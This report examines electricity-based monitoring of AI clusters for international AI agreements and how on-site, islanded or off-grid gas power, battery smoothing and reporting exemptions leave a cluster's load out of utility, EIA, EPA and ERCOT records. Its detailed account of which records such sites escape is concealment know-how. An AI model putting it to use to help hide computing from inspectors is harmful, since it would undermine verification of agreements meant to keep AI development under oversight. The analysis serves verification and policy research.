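# On-site and off-grid power for AI data centers, and what it hides from electricity-based monitoring

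## How electricity use can reveal a large AI cluster

On-site power is electricity that an AI data center generates for itself, usually by using natural gas in turbines, engines or fuel cells. Some sites also draw power from the public grid, while off-grid sites have no operating grid connection. Most companies choose on-site power for speed rather than secrecy, because a utility may need years to connect a very large customer and a gas plant at the site can start sooner.

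If governments agree to limit the training of advanced AI systems, each will want to know whether the others are complying. Several researchers have proposed checking this through electricity-based monitoring, which means using grid, utility or metering data to find AI clusters or to verify what their owners declare. A cluster is a large group of specialised chips that share a fast network and can work on a single computation. The proposal relies on the facts that chips need power to compute and that anyone who buys a lot of power has to deal with a utility.

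### From chips to megawatts

Data center operators rarely publish the computing performance of their hardware, so *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the data center industry, treats power capacity in megawatts as one of the most useful proxies for it. The conversion starts with the power each chip draws. Nvidia's H100, the usual reference chip for AI computing, has a rated power of 700 watts. Nvidia's own server for it, the DGX H100, holds eight of the chips and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts (kW), or 1.275 kW per chip, because it also powers ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans.

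In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) use this figure to estimate that a cluster of 100,000 H100s (the "reference cluster" below) needs about 130 megawatts (MW). That is as much electricity as about 130,000 American homes use, by the rule of thumb that Pilz and Heim use of one megawatt per thousand households.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which examines the cluster size at which each verification method stops working, uses a rounder figure of 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 kW each. (An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, whatever chip supplies it.) At that rate, the reference cluster would draw 100 MW. Both papers cite Nvidia's data sheet for the same server, and their figures differ because of rounding. The difference hardly matters when searching for an unknown site, but it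 would matter a good deal to an inspector checking a declared number of chips. A server load of 130 MW implies 130,000 chips at 1 kW each, but only about 100,000 at the server's full rating.

Neither figure includes the electricity used for cooling or lost in power conversion. Pilz and Heim estimate that these take 10 to 40 percent of a data center's electricity, and as little as 5 percent at the best sites. A meter at the edge of the reference cluster's site would therefore read between 137 and 217 MW with every server at full power. The hardware usually runs below its rated power, so the reading would usually be lower.

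Electricity use can also help estimate how much computing a site has done. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests converting the energy that reaches a data center into floating-point operations (FLOP), which researchers use to measure the size of a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, estimates that 16 H100s need 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP if they use a low-precision number format and reach half of their peak speed. That is roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each chip, and 10²⁰ for the reference cluster. At that speed, the cluster would pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the total above which the draft forbids training, in a little under three hours, using about 360 megawatt-hours of electricity.

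The weakness of this estimate is that it relies on assumptions about the chips' generation, utilisation and number format, which an electricity meter doesn't show. An error in any of these assumptions directly affects the estimate. Wasil and colleagues concede that such coarse measurements may catch only large violations.

### The records of an ordinary grid connection

Suppose the owner of the reference cluster buys all its power from the local utility. Well before the first chip arrives, the owner files an interconnection request, a formal application to connect a load (or a generator) to the grid. The utility needs to know how many megawatts the customer wants, where, and from what date, so it can work out whether its lines will carry them. A load of this size also concerns the grid operator, which balances supply and demand across a region. Regulators can usually ask for the file, while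 the public tends to get a summary, if anything.

The next document is a supply contract, which sets the capacity, price and term. Both parties know its contents, and a state regulator may too if the utility needs approval for special terms. Outsiders often get a version with commercially sensitive parts redacted. A foreign government has no right to see either document, so it would need a spy, a leak or an information-sharing agreement.

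The physical connection is much harder to keep private. Power reaches a large site at high voltage, and Pilz and Heim describe how large data centers have their own substations to lower the voltage for the equipment. The draft treaty's appendix on power monitoring also mentions the large transmission lines that such a site needs. Neighbors can see a new substation from the road, and a foreign state can photograph it from orbit without permission. But a substation shows only how much power a site could draw, so one built for 200 MW looks the same whether the data halls are full of chips or empty.

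The meter records actual use, but even fewer organizations can see its readings. The utility holds them, and the grid operator knows at least the flow through its own network. The national regulator may know little. According to a letter published by Senator Warren's office, US distribution utilities already report their electricity sales and prices every year to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency. However, a utility's total sales don't show how much electricity went to data centers. In March 2026 the EIA began three voluntary pilot surveys of 196 companies it had identified as having data centers in Texas, Washington state, and the area of Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It asked each company about at least one site. In a letter, the EIA's Administrator called the pilots a necessary step towards a compulsory national survey, with questions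 on annual consumption and on generation behind the meter. When the EIA made that plan known, Senator Warren's office called it the first of its kind in *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026).

Others have only partial data. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* mentions private firms whose data sets give direct or indirect information about data centers. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Information is Power* (2026), an advocacy paper calling for Congress to make reporting compulsory, says that grid operators have to plan on conservative and costly assumptions, and that researchers have to reconstruct consumption from too little primary data. An advocacy group has reason to stress the gaps, but the EIA's need to begin with voluntary pilots also suggests that data are lacking.

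Hourly meter readings show how a site's load varies over the day. An office building draws far more power at midday than at midnight. AI chips are too expensive to leave idle, so their owners tend to run them around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten identify the resulting high, continuous load, with little variation between day and night, as the signature to look for in utility records. At full power, the reference cluster would use about 3,100 megawatt-hours a day, spread almost evenly. A utility with hourly data could pick out that pattern in minutes, but a statistics office that receives only an annual total could not.

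### What the verification literature would do with them

The proposals use power data for two different jobs, searching for clusters that nobody has declared and checking the ones that somebody has.

Wasil and colleagues discuss energy monitoring as a way to search for AI clusters. They class it among "national technical means", an arms control term for methods a state can use to watch another state without its consent. The monitoring can be passive, using grid data obtained by spies, or active, using devices that measure activity on the grid. As a precedent, they cite economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suggested that the growth figures were too high where the two diverged. The comparison is apt but limited, because a single building is a much smaller target than a national growth rate.

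Scher and Thiergart propose that intelligence services survey existing grids and off-grid generation for the demand of large AI data centers, which they call "power grid analysis". They also propose "power accounting", in which inspectors calculate the expected power draw from the number and type of chips an operator has declared, then compare it with the actual draw. A higher actual draw suggests undeclared chips. They warn that the comparison becomes difficult where a site mixes older and newer chips, or AI chips with ordinary servers, because the expected draw is then uncertain. If an agreement requires an operator to switch a data center off, the site's power draw can also help to confirm that it has done so, provided the inspectors know what backup generation it has.

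The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues treats anomalous power draw as a reason to send inspectors. In its appendix, they also argue that governments can share electricity data more easily than other kinds of intelligence. They consider data centers above 100,000 H100-equivalents hard to hide, partly because of their power draw, and think intelligence services could probably locate sites with as few as about 10,000.

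Koopmanschap and Barten are more doubtful because power monitoring in their scheme, unlike satellite monitoring, depends on the utility's cooperation, which a hostile government can refuse. Wasil and colleagues would answer that spies can get the data without permission. Each position is right about some of the data. A foreign state can freely watch substations and transmission lines, but the hourly readings that would show a flat load are stored on a utility's computers, and an intelligence operation to get them might fail. Koopmanschap and Barten see power monitoring mainly as a complement to satellite imagery. A building that looks ordinary from above may still draw an unusual amount of power, and because the two sources are independent, combining them narrows the list of suspected sites more than either does alone.

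### Other customers with the same load

A flat load alone does not identify an AI cluster, because many other customers also run day and night, and smaller clusters have more customers with similar loads. The table shows Pilz and Heim's estimates of the number of data centers, with 70 percent confidence intervals, alongside the customers that Koopmanschap and Barten list as having similar loads.

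| H100-equivalents | Draw at 1 kW each | Data centers above that size worldwide, 2023 | Other customers with a steady load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 110–225 | The largest cryptocurrency mines |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335–1,325 | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants, large hospital and university campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | Large hospitals, hotels, cold stores, supermarkets, telephone exchanges |
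| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000–30,000 | Mid-size businesses, in the millions in the US alone |

Pilz and Heim made no estimate at 1 MW, so Koopmanschap and Barten infer the range for 1 MW from the counts above and below that size. The counts date from July 2023, before much of the recent building for AI. Even then, Pilz and Heim expected to have missed many sites, especially smaller company-owned data centers and those in China, so the counts are best read as minimums.

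Cryptocurrency mines are the hardest facilities to tell apart from AI clusters by their electricity use, because they also run halls full of chips without a break. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an EIA count of 137 such sites in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. That averages 75 MW a site, and the largest reach 500 MW. Even a building known to be a data center may not be used for AI. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate from 2024 that more than 80 percent of data center power went to other work.

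At the scale of the reference cluster, an intelligence service could check every candidate site one at a time, since the list would contain a few hundred data centers and some mines and heavy industry. At 10 MW the list runs to thousands of sites, and at 100 kW it is too long to be useful. Koopmanschap and Barten also rate power monitoring as less effective for smaller clusters. Where nobody is trying to hide, they judge that it works at 100,000 H100-equivalents, works in part at 10,000 and at 1,000, and fails at 100. The draft treaty would require owners to declare any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s draw about 20 kW, so for clusters near that limit, enforcement would have to rely on sales records, interviews and police work.

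Two trends reduce the power that a cluster of concern draws at any one site, which moves it down this table. One is efficiency. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement in computing per watt of about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, chips two years newer than the H100 would do the reference cluster's work on about 50 MW. Better training methods also reduce the amount of computing needed, by about a factor of three a year on the estimate they use. The other trend is distributed training, in which separate data centers work on one model over long-distance links. Scher and Thiergart imagine 100,000 H100s split among 20 sites of 5,000. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, which they think is too little to help find a secret data center. Splitting the work would carry a penalty, but they judge that a government set on breaking an agreement could tolerate one of, say,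 30 percent. This is a large part of why they would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for data centers.

All of this assumes that the electricity comes through a utility's wires. A utility meter measures only the power that passes between the grid and the customer, so it misses behind-the-meter power, which is generated on the customer's side. If the reference cluster had 100 MW of gas turbines running beside it, the meter would register 30 MW, the draw of about 23,000 H100s. If the cluster generated all 130 MW itself and had no grid connection, there would be no utility meter to read, no application to connect to the grid, and no contract for grid power. The chips would compute just as fast and the load would be just as flat, but only the site's operators would have a reading of it.

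## Which electricity records remain when a site generates its own power

A fully off-grid site has no utility records, but many sites that generate their own power keep a grid connection or plan to add one later. What an outsider can learn about such a site depends partly on what the connection allows and partly on which reporting rules cover the site. Some rules apply to anything connected to the grid, and others apply to any data center above a certain size.

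### Four kinds of connection

Developers use "behind-the-meter", "off-grid", "islanded" and "microgrid" almost interchangeably. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, instead sorts sites by what can flow through the wires.

A grid-supplied site takes all its power from the grid and keeps generators only for backup. A grid-parallel site can use its own generators and the grid at the same time. An export-only site runs on its own plant and can sell surplus power to the grid, but is not allowed to buy grid power for the data center. An off-grid site has no operating connection to the grid.

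| Connection | Interconnection request | Metered imports | Registration with the grid operator | Electrical effects on the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-supplied | Yes, for the whole load | All consumption | As a large load, where the rules require it | Yes |
| Grid-parallel | Yes, for the imports it wants and for any exports | Only what the local plant does not supply | As a load, and often as a generator | Yes |
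| Export-only | Yes, for the generators | None for the data center, but the meter records exports | As a generator | Yes, through the power plant |
| Off-grid | None, unless the owner has applied for a later connection | None | None | None |

A site is "islanded" when it is running electrically separate from the grid, whether or not it has a grid connection. A grid-connected site islands itself by opening the breaker between it and the grid, and reconnects by closing it. The utility would notice the load disappear and return, so temporary islanding leaves its own record.

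Export-only sites are connected to the grid, though they are easy to mistake for off-grid sites because neither buys power. The data center's supply circuit joins a power plant that is wired to the grid, so the site still affects the grid's frequency. Anyone who knows the plant's output can also work out the data center's load by comparing that output with the site's exports. In May 2026 the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved an arrangement that subtracts a 760 MW data center's consumption from the output of a 1,099 MW gas plant in Freestone County. With both at full power, only 339 MW would reach the grid.

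Interconnection requests are plentiful, but they are weak evidence that a cluster exists, because many of the proposed projects may never be built. By late July 2026, large customers had asked ERCOT, which operates the main Texas grid, for 474 gigawatts (GW), more than five times the grid's record demand, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026). About 90 percent of that was for data centers, and most of it cannot be built soon. ERCOT has provisionally admitted 362 large customers to its first group for study and excluded 373, according to KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026). It is also asking for proof that the admitted projects are ready to build, such as a deed or lease and permits.

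### What the meter reads at a 1,000 MW data center

Holbrook and colleagues illustrate grid-parallel supply with a data center that needs 1,000 MW. At the reference cluster's rate of 130 MW per 100,000 chips, that is enough for about 770,000 H100s. They vary the amount of local generation and the import limit, which is the most power the site may draw from the grid. The table shows what the utility's meter would read, and how many H100s a monitor would infer from that reading, if the data center ran at full load and used as much of its own power as it could.

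| Local generation | Import limit | Meter reading | H100s inferred | Reading if all local generation fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 MW | 1,000 MW | 750 MW | 580,000 | 1,000 MW |
| 1,200 MW | 1,000 MW | 0 | 0 | 1,000 MW |
| 1,200 MW | 250 MW | 0 | 0 | 250 MW, after the site sheds 750 MW of load |

In the first case, the meter does not record a quarter of the load. In the second, it records none of the load, but the interconnection request in the utility's files still shows that the customer is entitled to 1,000 MW. The third case is the hardest to monitor because the request covers only a quarter of the real load and the meter may read zero for months.

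Sites have an ordinary commercial reason to choose the third arrangement, because one that requests 250 MW from the grid needs less transmission capacity than one that requests 1,000 MW. Texas allows this through private use networks, in which ERCOT nets a site's generation against its load at a single connection. One version of the framework is for sites that limit how much power they will draw from the grid.

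The true load is still recoverable if someone knows what the local plant produced:

consumption = imports + local generation − exports

The utility has the first and last terms. The plant's operator has the middle one and, for a grid-connected plant in the United States, usually has to report it to the federal government. For grid-parallel and export-only sites, the evidence therefore still exists, but part of it is in the plant operator's records instead of the utility's.

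### Sites that run alone first and connect later

Many developers want a grid connection but can't wait for one. They start on their own generators as a "bridge" until the utility connects them, then keep the generators as backup. According to Holbrook and colleagues, this is the most popular approach because a large grid supplies power more cheaply and reliably than one plant can. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did this at Colossus 1, its data center in Memphis.

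In *Bypassing the Grid*, a survey of data centers with their own power by the market research firm Cleanview, Thomas puts the wait for a grid connection at up to seven years in parts of Virginia. At Meta's data center in El Paso, 813 small gas generators totaling 366 MW will run off-grid for the first five years and may then join the local utility's system. At Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus built for OpenAI, on-site turbines let large training runs begin before the full grid connection was ready.

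A bridge site's electricity records reach a monitor late, and at different times. An owner who wants a grid connection as soon as possible applies early, so the request may sit in a utility's queue for years while the data center is already running. The substation and transmission line come later, and meter readings come last. A government that relied on meter readings would learn about El Paso's consumption five years after it began. The reference cluster could pass the draft treaty's training limit in under three hours, so the utility's queue is far more useful than its meters for finding bridge sites in time.

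On-site power built as a bridge to a grid connection sometimes remains the main supply. Some developers expect their on-site system to run 99 or 99.9 percent of the time and want the grid only to cover the rest. If the grid covered every outage, the utility's meter would record the data center's use for between 9 and 88 hours a year. Other projects stall before they connect. Haynes Strader of the developer Skybox Datacenters said in an interview for *Off-Grid Data Centers*, a report by Troutman, a law firm that advises the industry, that newer projects would begin behind the meter "with a hope to eventually interconnect to the grid". Such a project may never apply for a connection, and if the owner abandons the plan to connect, the site stays off-grid permanently.

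### Load swings that other grid users can measure

An AI cluster's load looks flat in hourly readings, but it can vary greatly from moment to moment. During training, thousands of chips compute the same step together and then slow down while they exchange results, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls.

Holbrook and colleagues report that power demand at Colossus 1 swung by 10 to 20 MW several times a second. The gas turbines couldn't follow changes that fast, and the oscillations twisted the shafts that join turbine to generator, which shortens their life. xAI responded with a first phase of 150 MW of Tesla Megapacks, large batteries that can charge when the chips slow down and discharge when they speed up.

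On a shared grid, some of this movement reaches other customers. When load exceeds generation, every spinning generator on the grid slows slightly and the frequency falls below its normal 60 hertz (Hz), and when load drops, the frequency rises. For a regular swing, a standard approximation gives the size of the change:

Δf = f₀P / (2HSω)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, P is half the difference between the highest and lowest power in each swing, S is the combined rating of the running generators, and ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. H is the energy stored in the spinning machines, expressed as seconds of full output, and is typically about 4.

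If a load swings by 20 MW three times a second on a grid with 80,000 MW of generators running, roughly what Texas needs in hot weather, the grid's frequency would move by about 0.00005 Hz. That is far smaller than the normal variation in grid frequency. On an isolated network with 200 MW of generators, the same swing would move the frequency by about 0.02 Hz, 400 times as much, but outsiders can't reach that network to measure it.

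The formula averages over a whole grid, so it understates the swing near the cluster. Nearby lines and substations carry the swing before the rest of the grid absorbs it, and a sensor there could detect it in the local voltage. Wasil and colleagues' idea of active monitoring is therefore more plausible for checking a suspected site than for searching a country. Long recordings also help separate a regularly repeating swing from noise.

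Batteries make this method less reliable even at grid-connected sites. A battery that protects a turbine also smooths the load that the grid carries, so a flat signal doesn't rule out a training cluster. Batteries are becoming common. The chief financial officer of Liberty Energy, a power supplier, said in July 2026 that its data center clients had battery power averaging half their gas capacity. Fuel cells also need buffering, usually from supercapacitors, which release stored energy faster than batteries do.

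Large, sudden changes are much easier to detect. If the first 1,000 MW site in the table disconnected from the grid while importing 750 MW, the frequency of the same 80,000 MW grid would begin to rise by about 0.07 Hz per second, and ordinary frequency monitors would detect it. Troutman describes cases in Texas in which large loads dropped off the grid during ordinary disturbances, and grid officials are now writing technical requirements in response. An off-grid cluster can trip, restart or change its load sharply without affecting the grid's frequency.

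### Federal surveys that leave out off-grid plants

EIA runs the main federal survey of power plants, Form EIA-860. Under its current instructions, an existing plant of 1 MW or more must respond only if its generators, or the facility that houses them, are connected to the grid and can draw power from it or deliver power to it. A planned plant must report if it "will be connected". So the owner of an off-grid AI cluster does not have to report its generators on this form, however large they are.

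The same condition applies to Form EIA-923, on which EIA collects electricity generation and fuel use. The agency's other regular surveys also depend on the grid. EIA's *Supporting Statement for Electric Power Surveys* (2026) describes hourly data from 63 balancing authorities (which match supply and demand in each area) and yearly sales data from the companies that sell or deliver power. It proposes a larger list of respondents to cover every new generating unit, but none of the changes it lists extends the surveys to off-grid plants.

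A grid-connected plant leaves a more detailed record. Form EIA-860 lists its latitude and longitude, the rating of each generator, the grid voltage, and the gas pipelines that reach it, and the data appear in public databases. Form EIA-923 supplies the missing term in the equation above, yearly for most plants and monthly for a sample. A monitor could use the two forms to spot a 1,200 MW plant beside a data center that seems to buy no power.

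Bridge plants do not fit the categories well. Read literally, the rules require an owner who expects to connect within five years to list the plant while it is planned, but not while it runs without a grid connection. The owner must list it again once the utility connects it.

Off-grid plants are also exempt from some emissions reporting. The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Acid Rain Program requires many fossil-fuel plants to measure their emissions continuously and report them hourly along with their output, so its data are one of the best public records of when a plant runs. In July 2026, Szabo told EPA's regional offices that the program does not apply to plants with no grid connection of any kind (*Clarification of Acid Rain Program Regulatory Provisions Concerning Islanded Power Generation Facilities*, 2026). A company had asked about a planned plant of about 500 MW that would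 supply only the data center next door.

The program covers generators that would have had to report on the 1990 edition of the same survey, Form 860, which applied to companies producing power "primarily for use by the public". EPA takes those words to require a grid connection, so selling power privately to one data center doesn't bring a plant into the program. The memo is guidance rather than a final ruling on any plant, and state agencies generally handle the permits. Under the memo, a plant that connects to the grid later may come under the program, so a bridge site could begin reporting to EPA years after it starts operating.

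### Texas rules and laws that exempt off-grid supply

Texas has the most detailed rules for large electricity users, but they also apply only to customers connected to the grid. Under Senate Bill 6, in force since June 2025, a customer of 75 MW or more must tell ERCOT about backup generation that could carry at least half its load. In an emergency, ERCOT can require the customer to use that generation or reduce its demand. The reference cluster would be large enough to qualify, but if it were off-grid, it would put no load on the ERCOT system and the law would not require it to report anything to ERCOT.

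Section 39.169 of the state's utilities code separately requires notice to ERCOT and a review by the utility commission when a data center connects to certain existing power plants, because a plant that used to serve the public may now serve one customer. The section applies to plants that were already registered as stand-alone generation in September 2025, so it does not cover a new plant that has only ever supplied one off-grid site.

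Texas also surveyed data centers directly. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit, and ERCOT sent 461 projects a survey of more than 250 questions, with a section on "power self-sufficiency". ERCOT chose the projects from those that had requested at least 25 MW from the grid, so the survey left out any site that never requested grid power. The answers could show how much generation each project planned for itself, but they are confidential unless the developer agrees to publish them. By December, 95 percent of the projects had responded, but KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported that only six were willing to publish their answers. ERCOT thought that developers were reluctant to reveal exact locations and offered to publish only the county.

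A newer federal measure has a similar gap. According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has approved a proposal that would have utilities enter customers of 50 MW or more in a register of large loads. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, has also proposed standards for computing loads of at least 50 MW supplied at more than 100 kilovolts. The register could give a government a list of candidate sites, but it would omit off-grid clusters because they have no utility to enter them.

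Some legislators want to exempt off-grid power from utility regulation. The Decentralized Access to Technology Alternatives Act, or DATA Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in January 2026, would exempt private off-grid power systems from regulation by FERC and the Department of Energy. According to Troutman, it would also make clear that off-grid data centers need not follow NERC's standards. New Hampshire adopted a law in late 2025 that lets companies generate, transmit and sell power without state utility oversight if their facilities are not connected to the grid. Under such a law, neither the data center nor its power supplier has to report to the utility regulator.

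Sponsors of these exemptions aim to cut the cost and delay of compliance. The gap in the records is a side effect, but a developer with something to hide could use it. Ownership can matter where no exemption exists. Brandon Lobb, a partner at Troutman, warns energy companies to make sure that an off-grid arrangement doesn't turn them into a regulated utility. This isn't a concern in many areas of Texas, because the state opened electricity sales to competition more than 20 years ago.

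### Reporting duties that follow the data center

Other rules set their threshold by the size of the data center, regardless of its power supply. In November 2026 EIA proposed Form EIA-872, a yearly survey of all US data centers designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) says the agency expects 1,400 respondents and plans to begin in 2027. According to 商傳媒, the survey's definition includes campuses where several buildings share power and cooling. That definition doesn't require a grid connection, so an off-grid cluster of about 800 H100s or more would report to EIA.

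EIA had planned to make the survey compulsory, but its proposal doesn't say whether companies will have to answer. The form also still needs approval, and comments stay open until January 26, 2027. Companies may resist. The journalist Laila Kearney recalls that EIA halted a 2024 survey of cryptocurrency miners after two of them sued. EIA would collect the answers under a law that protects confidential statistics, so even a successful survey would give the public only national or other combined totals, which foreign inspectors could not use to check a single site.

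A bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026 (H.R. 9183), would go further. It would cover any AI facility, or connected group of facilities, with a peak load or rated capacity above 50 MW. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) explains that operators would report their environmental impacts to EPA each year, and that EPA would publish everything except confidential business information. The reference cluster would have to report even if it were off-grid. The bill was still in committee in late 2026, and it does not set the amount of the penalty.

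The European Union already imposes a duty of this kind. Its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive applies to data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power, and a 2024 regulation requires their operators to report energy use and other figures to a European database every year. An off-grid cluster of about 400 H100s would reach the threshold. But the directive exempts data centers that serve only defence or civil protection, including some of the sites that another government would most want to check.

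Any such survey works only if the agency knows where to send it. Researchers have had to count data centers by identifying the buildings. Tom's Hardware's *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 Terawatts of electricity* describes a Harvard-led study that took 675 candidate sites from a commercial database and confirmed 403 of them with satellite images and maps of building outlines. The team then estimated electricity use from each site's capacity, without meter readings. This method could count an off-grid site as easily as any other, but it would wrongly assign the site the fuel mix of the surrounding grid.

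EIA has looked outside electricity records for generators that its surveys miss. In a March 2026 notice, it acknowledged that companies often report backup generators inconsistently or leave them out, so it turned to the offices that issue air permits. According to comments by the Maine Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states, EIA sought emergency clearance in February to collect lists of permitted backup generators from 56 offices across the states, the District of Columbia and five territories.

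## How much AI computing runs on its own power

By autumn 2026, developers had announced more than 100 GW of private power plants for data centers in the United States, but only about 4 GW were running. Published figures range from 2 GW to 181 GW because they cover different project stages and countries and use different units. Only plants already running can keep a cluster's consumption off a utility's meter, so they matter most to electricity-based monitoring today. The planned plants suggest how common such sites may become.

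### From announcement to operation

Announcing a power plant costs a developer little. In mid-2026, Thomas sorted 59 US data centers by how far their plants had progressed.

| Stage | Projects | On-site capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 33 | 53.3 GW |
| Permitted | 16 | 32.5 GW |
| Under construction | 6 | 1.1 GW |
| Operating | 4 | 2.0 GW |

Operating plants made up about 2 percent of the total, and xAI's two sites near Memphis accounted for three quarters of that.

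Reaching one stage is weak evidence that a project will reach the next. Fermi America's website describes its Project Matador in Texas as under construction, but satellite images in Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* show no noticeable building work for months. Fermi has no tenant, so it can't raise the money to build. Permits can also be quick and cheap to get. Holbrook and colleagues found that a proposed 560 MW fuel cell plant in Texas got its air permit in under four weeks for $900. Equipment orders are better evidence because manufacturers demand deposits, but some speculators order turbines without having a site for them and resell their place in the queue.

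The amount "under construction" depends on whether the term means the power plant or the whole campus. The table gives 1.1 GW, but Thomas also uses a figure of about 7.8 GW, which includes campuses where construction has begun but the generators may not have arrived. At Stargate Frontier, a Texas campus for OpenAI, five buildings were going up before any generating equipment appeared in satellite images.

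According to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, published in October 2026, operating capacity had nearly doubled since June and capacity under construction had roughly quadrupled. Applying those increases to the figures in the table gives a little under 4 GW operating and a little over 4 GW under construction. In June, Thomas expected at most 3.2 GW to be operating by the end of the year.

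### Why the published totals differ

Four research firms produce most of the figures, and all of them sell data or forecasts about the industry. Cleanview, for example, used its October count to launch a paid tracking service. It reads permits, company filings and press releases, then checks progress with satellite images. Air permits often list the turbine models, so Cleanview's counts rest on better evidence than press releases alone. Most of the press releases Thomas found in February promised a mix of energy sources including renewables, but about 75 percent of the equipment he could identify ran on gas.

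BloombergNEF, Bloomberg's energy research firm, bases its totals on permits, news reports and company announcements, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Its totals are the largest of the four because they include many early proposals. Bloomberg Philanthropies, a charity that funds climate campaigns, commissioned BloombergNEF's latest study, *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), which argues that faster grid connections would be more sustainable than on-site gas. The study treats its total as a measure of potential scale rather than a forecast, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026).

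SemiAnalysis counts only binding orders that manufacturers have received for plants serving AI data centers. This should exclude most speculative projects, but outsiders can't check the count without buying the underlying data. The firm also has a reputation to protect because it predicted the growth of on-site gas early. Enverus, which sells research to the energy industry, instead forecasts how much demand on-site plants will serve. Haubert (2026) announces the results in *Behind-the-meter generation forecast* but explains little of the method.

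| Date (2026) | Firm | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Cleanview | 56 GW | 46 US data centers that plan to generate power |
| March | BloombergNEF | 114 GW | Gas plants planned worldwide, in 115 projects |
| Mid-year | Cleanview | About 90 GW | Plants at 59 US data centers, at all stages |
| August | Enverus | 22.5 GW | US data center demand that on-site plants will serve, 2026–2030 |
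| September | SemiAnalysis | 75 GW | Binding equipment orders |
| September | SemiAnalysis | About 3 GW | US computing load on such plants by the end of 2026 |
| October | Cleanview | Over 100 GW | More than 100 US plants, at all stages |
| November | BloombergNEF | 181 GW | Gas plants announced worldwide, 165 GW of them in the US |

Generating capacity is always larger than the computing load it supplies, because a plant also has to power the cooling and keep spare generators for breakdowns. Stargate Frontier will have 2,582 MW of engines for 1,400 MW of computing equipment, a ratio of 1.8. Enverus uses a lower ratio of 1.24 for industrial sites in general (31.6 GW of generating capacity for 25.5 GW of demand). At those ratios, SemiAnalysis's 3 GW of computing would need 3.7 to 5.5 GW of generators. Cleanview's October figure of just under 4 GW falls within that range, so Cleanview and SemiAnalysis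 roughly agree about how much is running.

They can differ more on plans, because developers often announce a campus at its final size. Joule Capital Partners plans 12 GW in Utah by 2032, has announced a deal for 4 GW of engines, and was aiming for 455 MW by the end of 2026. A researcher could reasonably record any of these figures.

Some of the planned capacity will never be built. Fortune's *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (2026) warns of "phantom projects" in BloombergNEF's data. IBTimes UK's *A Close Look Behind the Boom in Gas-Fired Power Projects* cites Global Energy Monitor, a nonprofit that tracks power plants, as saying that developers often seek power from several sources for one project. In July, BloombergNEF had a target start date for only 56 percent of the 124 GW it had counted by then, according to its *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data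 Center Capacity Outlook* (2026).

These figures allow only a rough estimate of how much AI computing is self-supplied. US data centers, including cryptocurrency mines, took about 64.4 GW from the grid in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026). Self-supplied computing, at 3 GW, is about 4 percent of the combined total. Its share of AI computing must be higher, since much of the grid power goes to other work. If AI still used only a fifth of the grid power, the upper limit in the 2024 estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite, the self-supplied share would be about 19 percent. AI's part of the total has grown since then, so the true US share is probably between 4 and 19 percent.

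### Why developers build their own plants

The main reason for on-site power is the wait for a grid connection, which can reach seven years in parts of Virginia. In Ohio, the utility AEP stopped signing agreements with new data centers in March 2023 and did not resume until July 2025. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) describes utilities that promise, say, 500 MW for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because transformers and other equipment are late. Enverus estimates that engines, fuel cells and smaller turbines take 18 to 24 months to start producing power, while a large, efficient gas plant can take up to 80 months.

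Waiting for a grid connection costs much more than building an off-grid plant. In September 2025 Nebius agreed to rent Microsoft 300 MW of AI computing for $17.4 billion over five years, or $11.6 million per megawatt a year. At that price, the reference cluster would earn about $1.5 billion a year. Holbrook and colleagues put the cost of an off-grid plant at about $5 billion per GW of computing, so a plant for the reference cluster would cost about $650 million, or five months' rent. Waiting three years for the grid would mean losing about $4.5 billion in rent.

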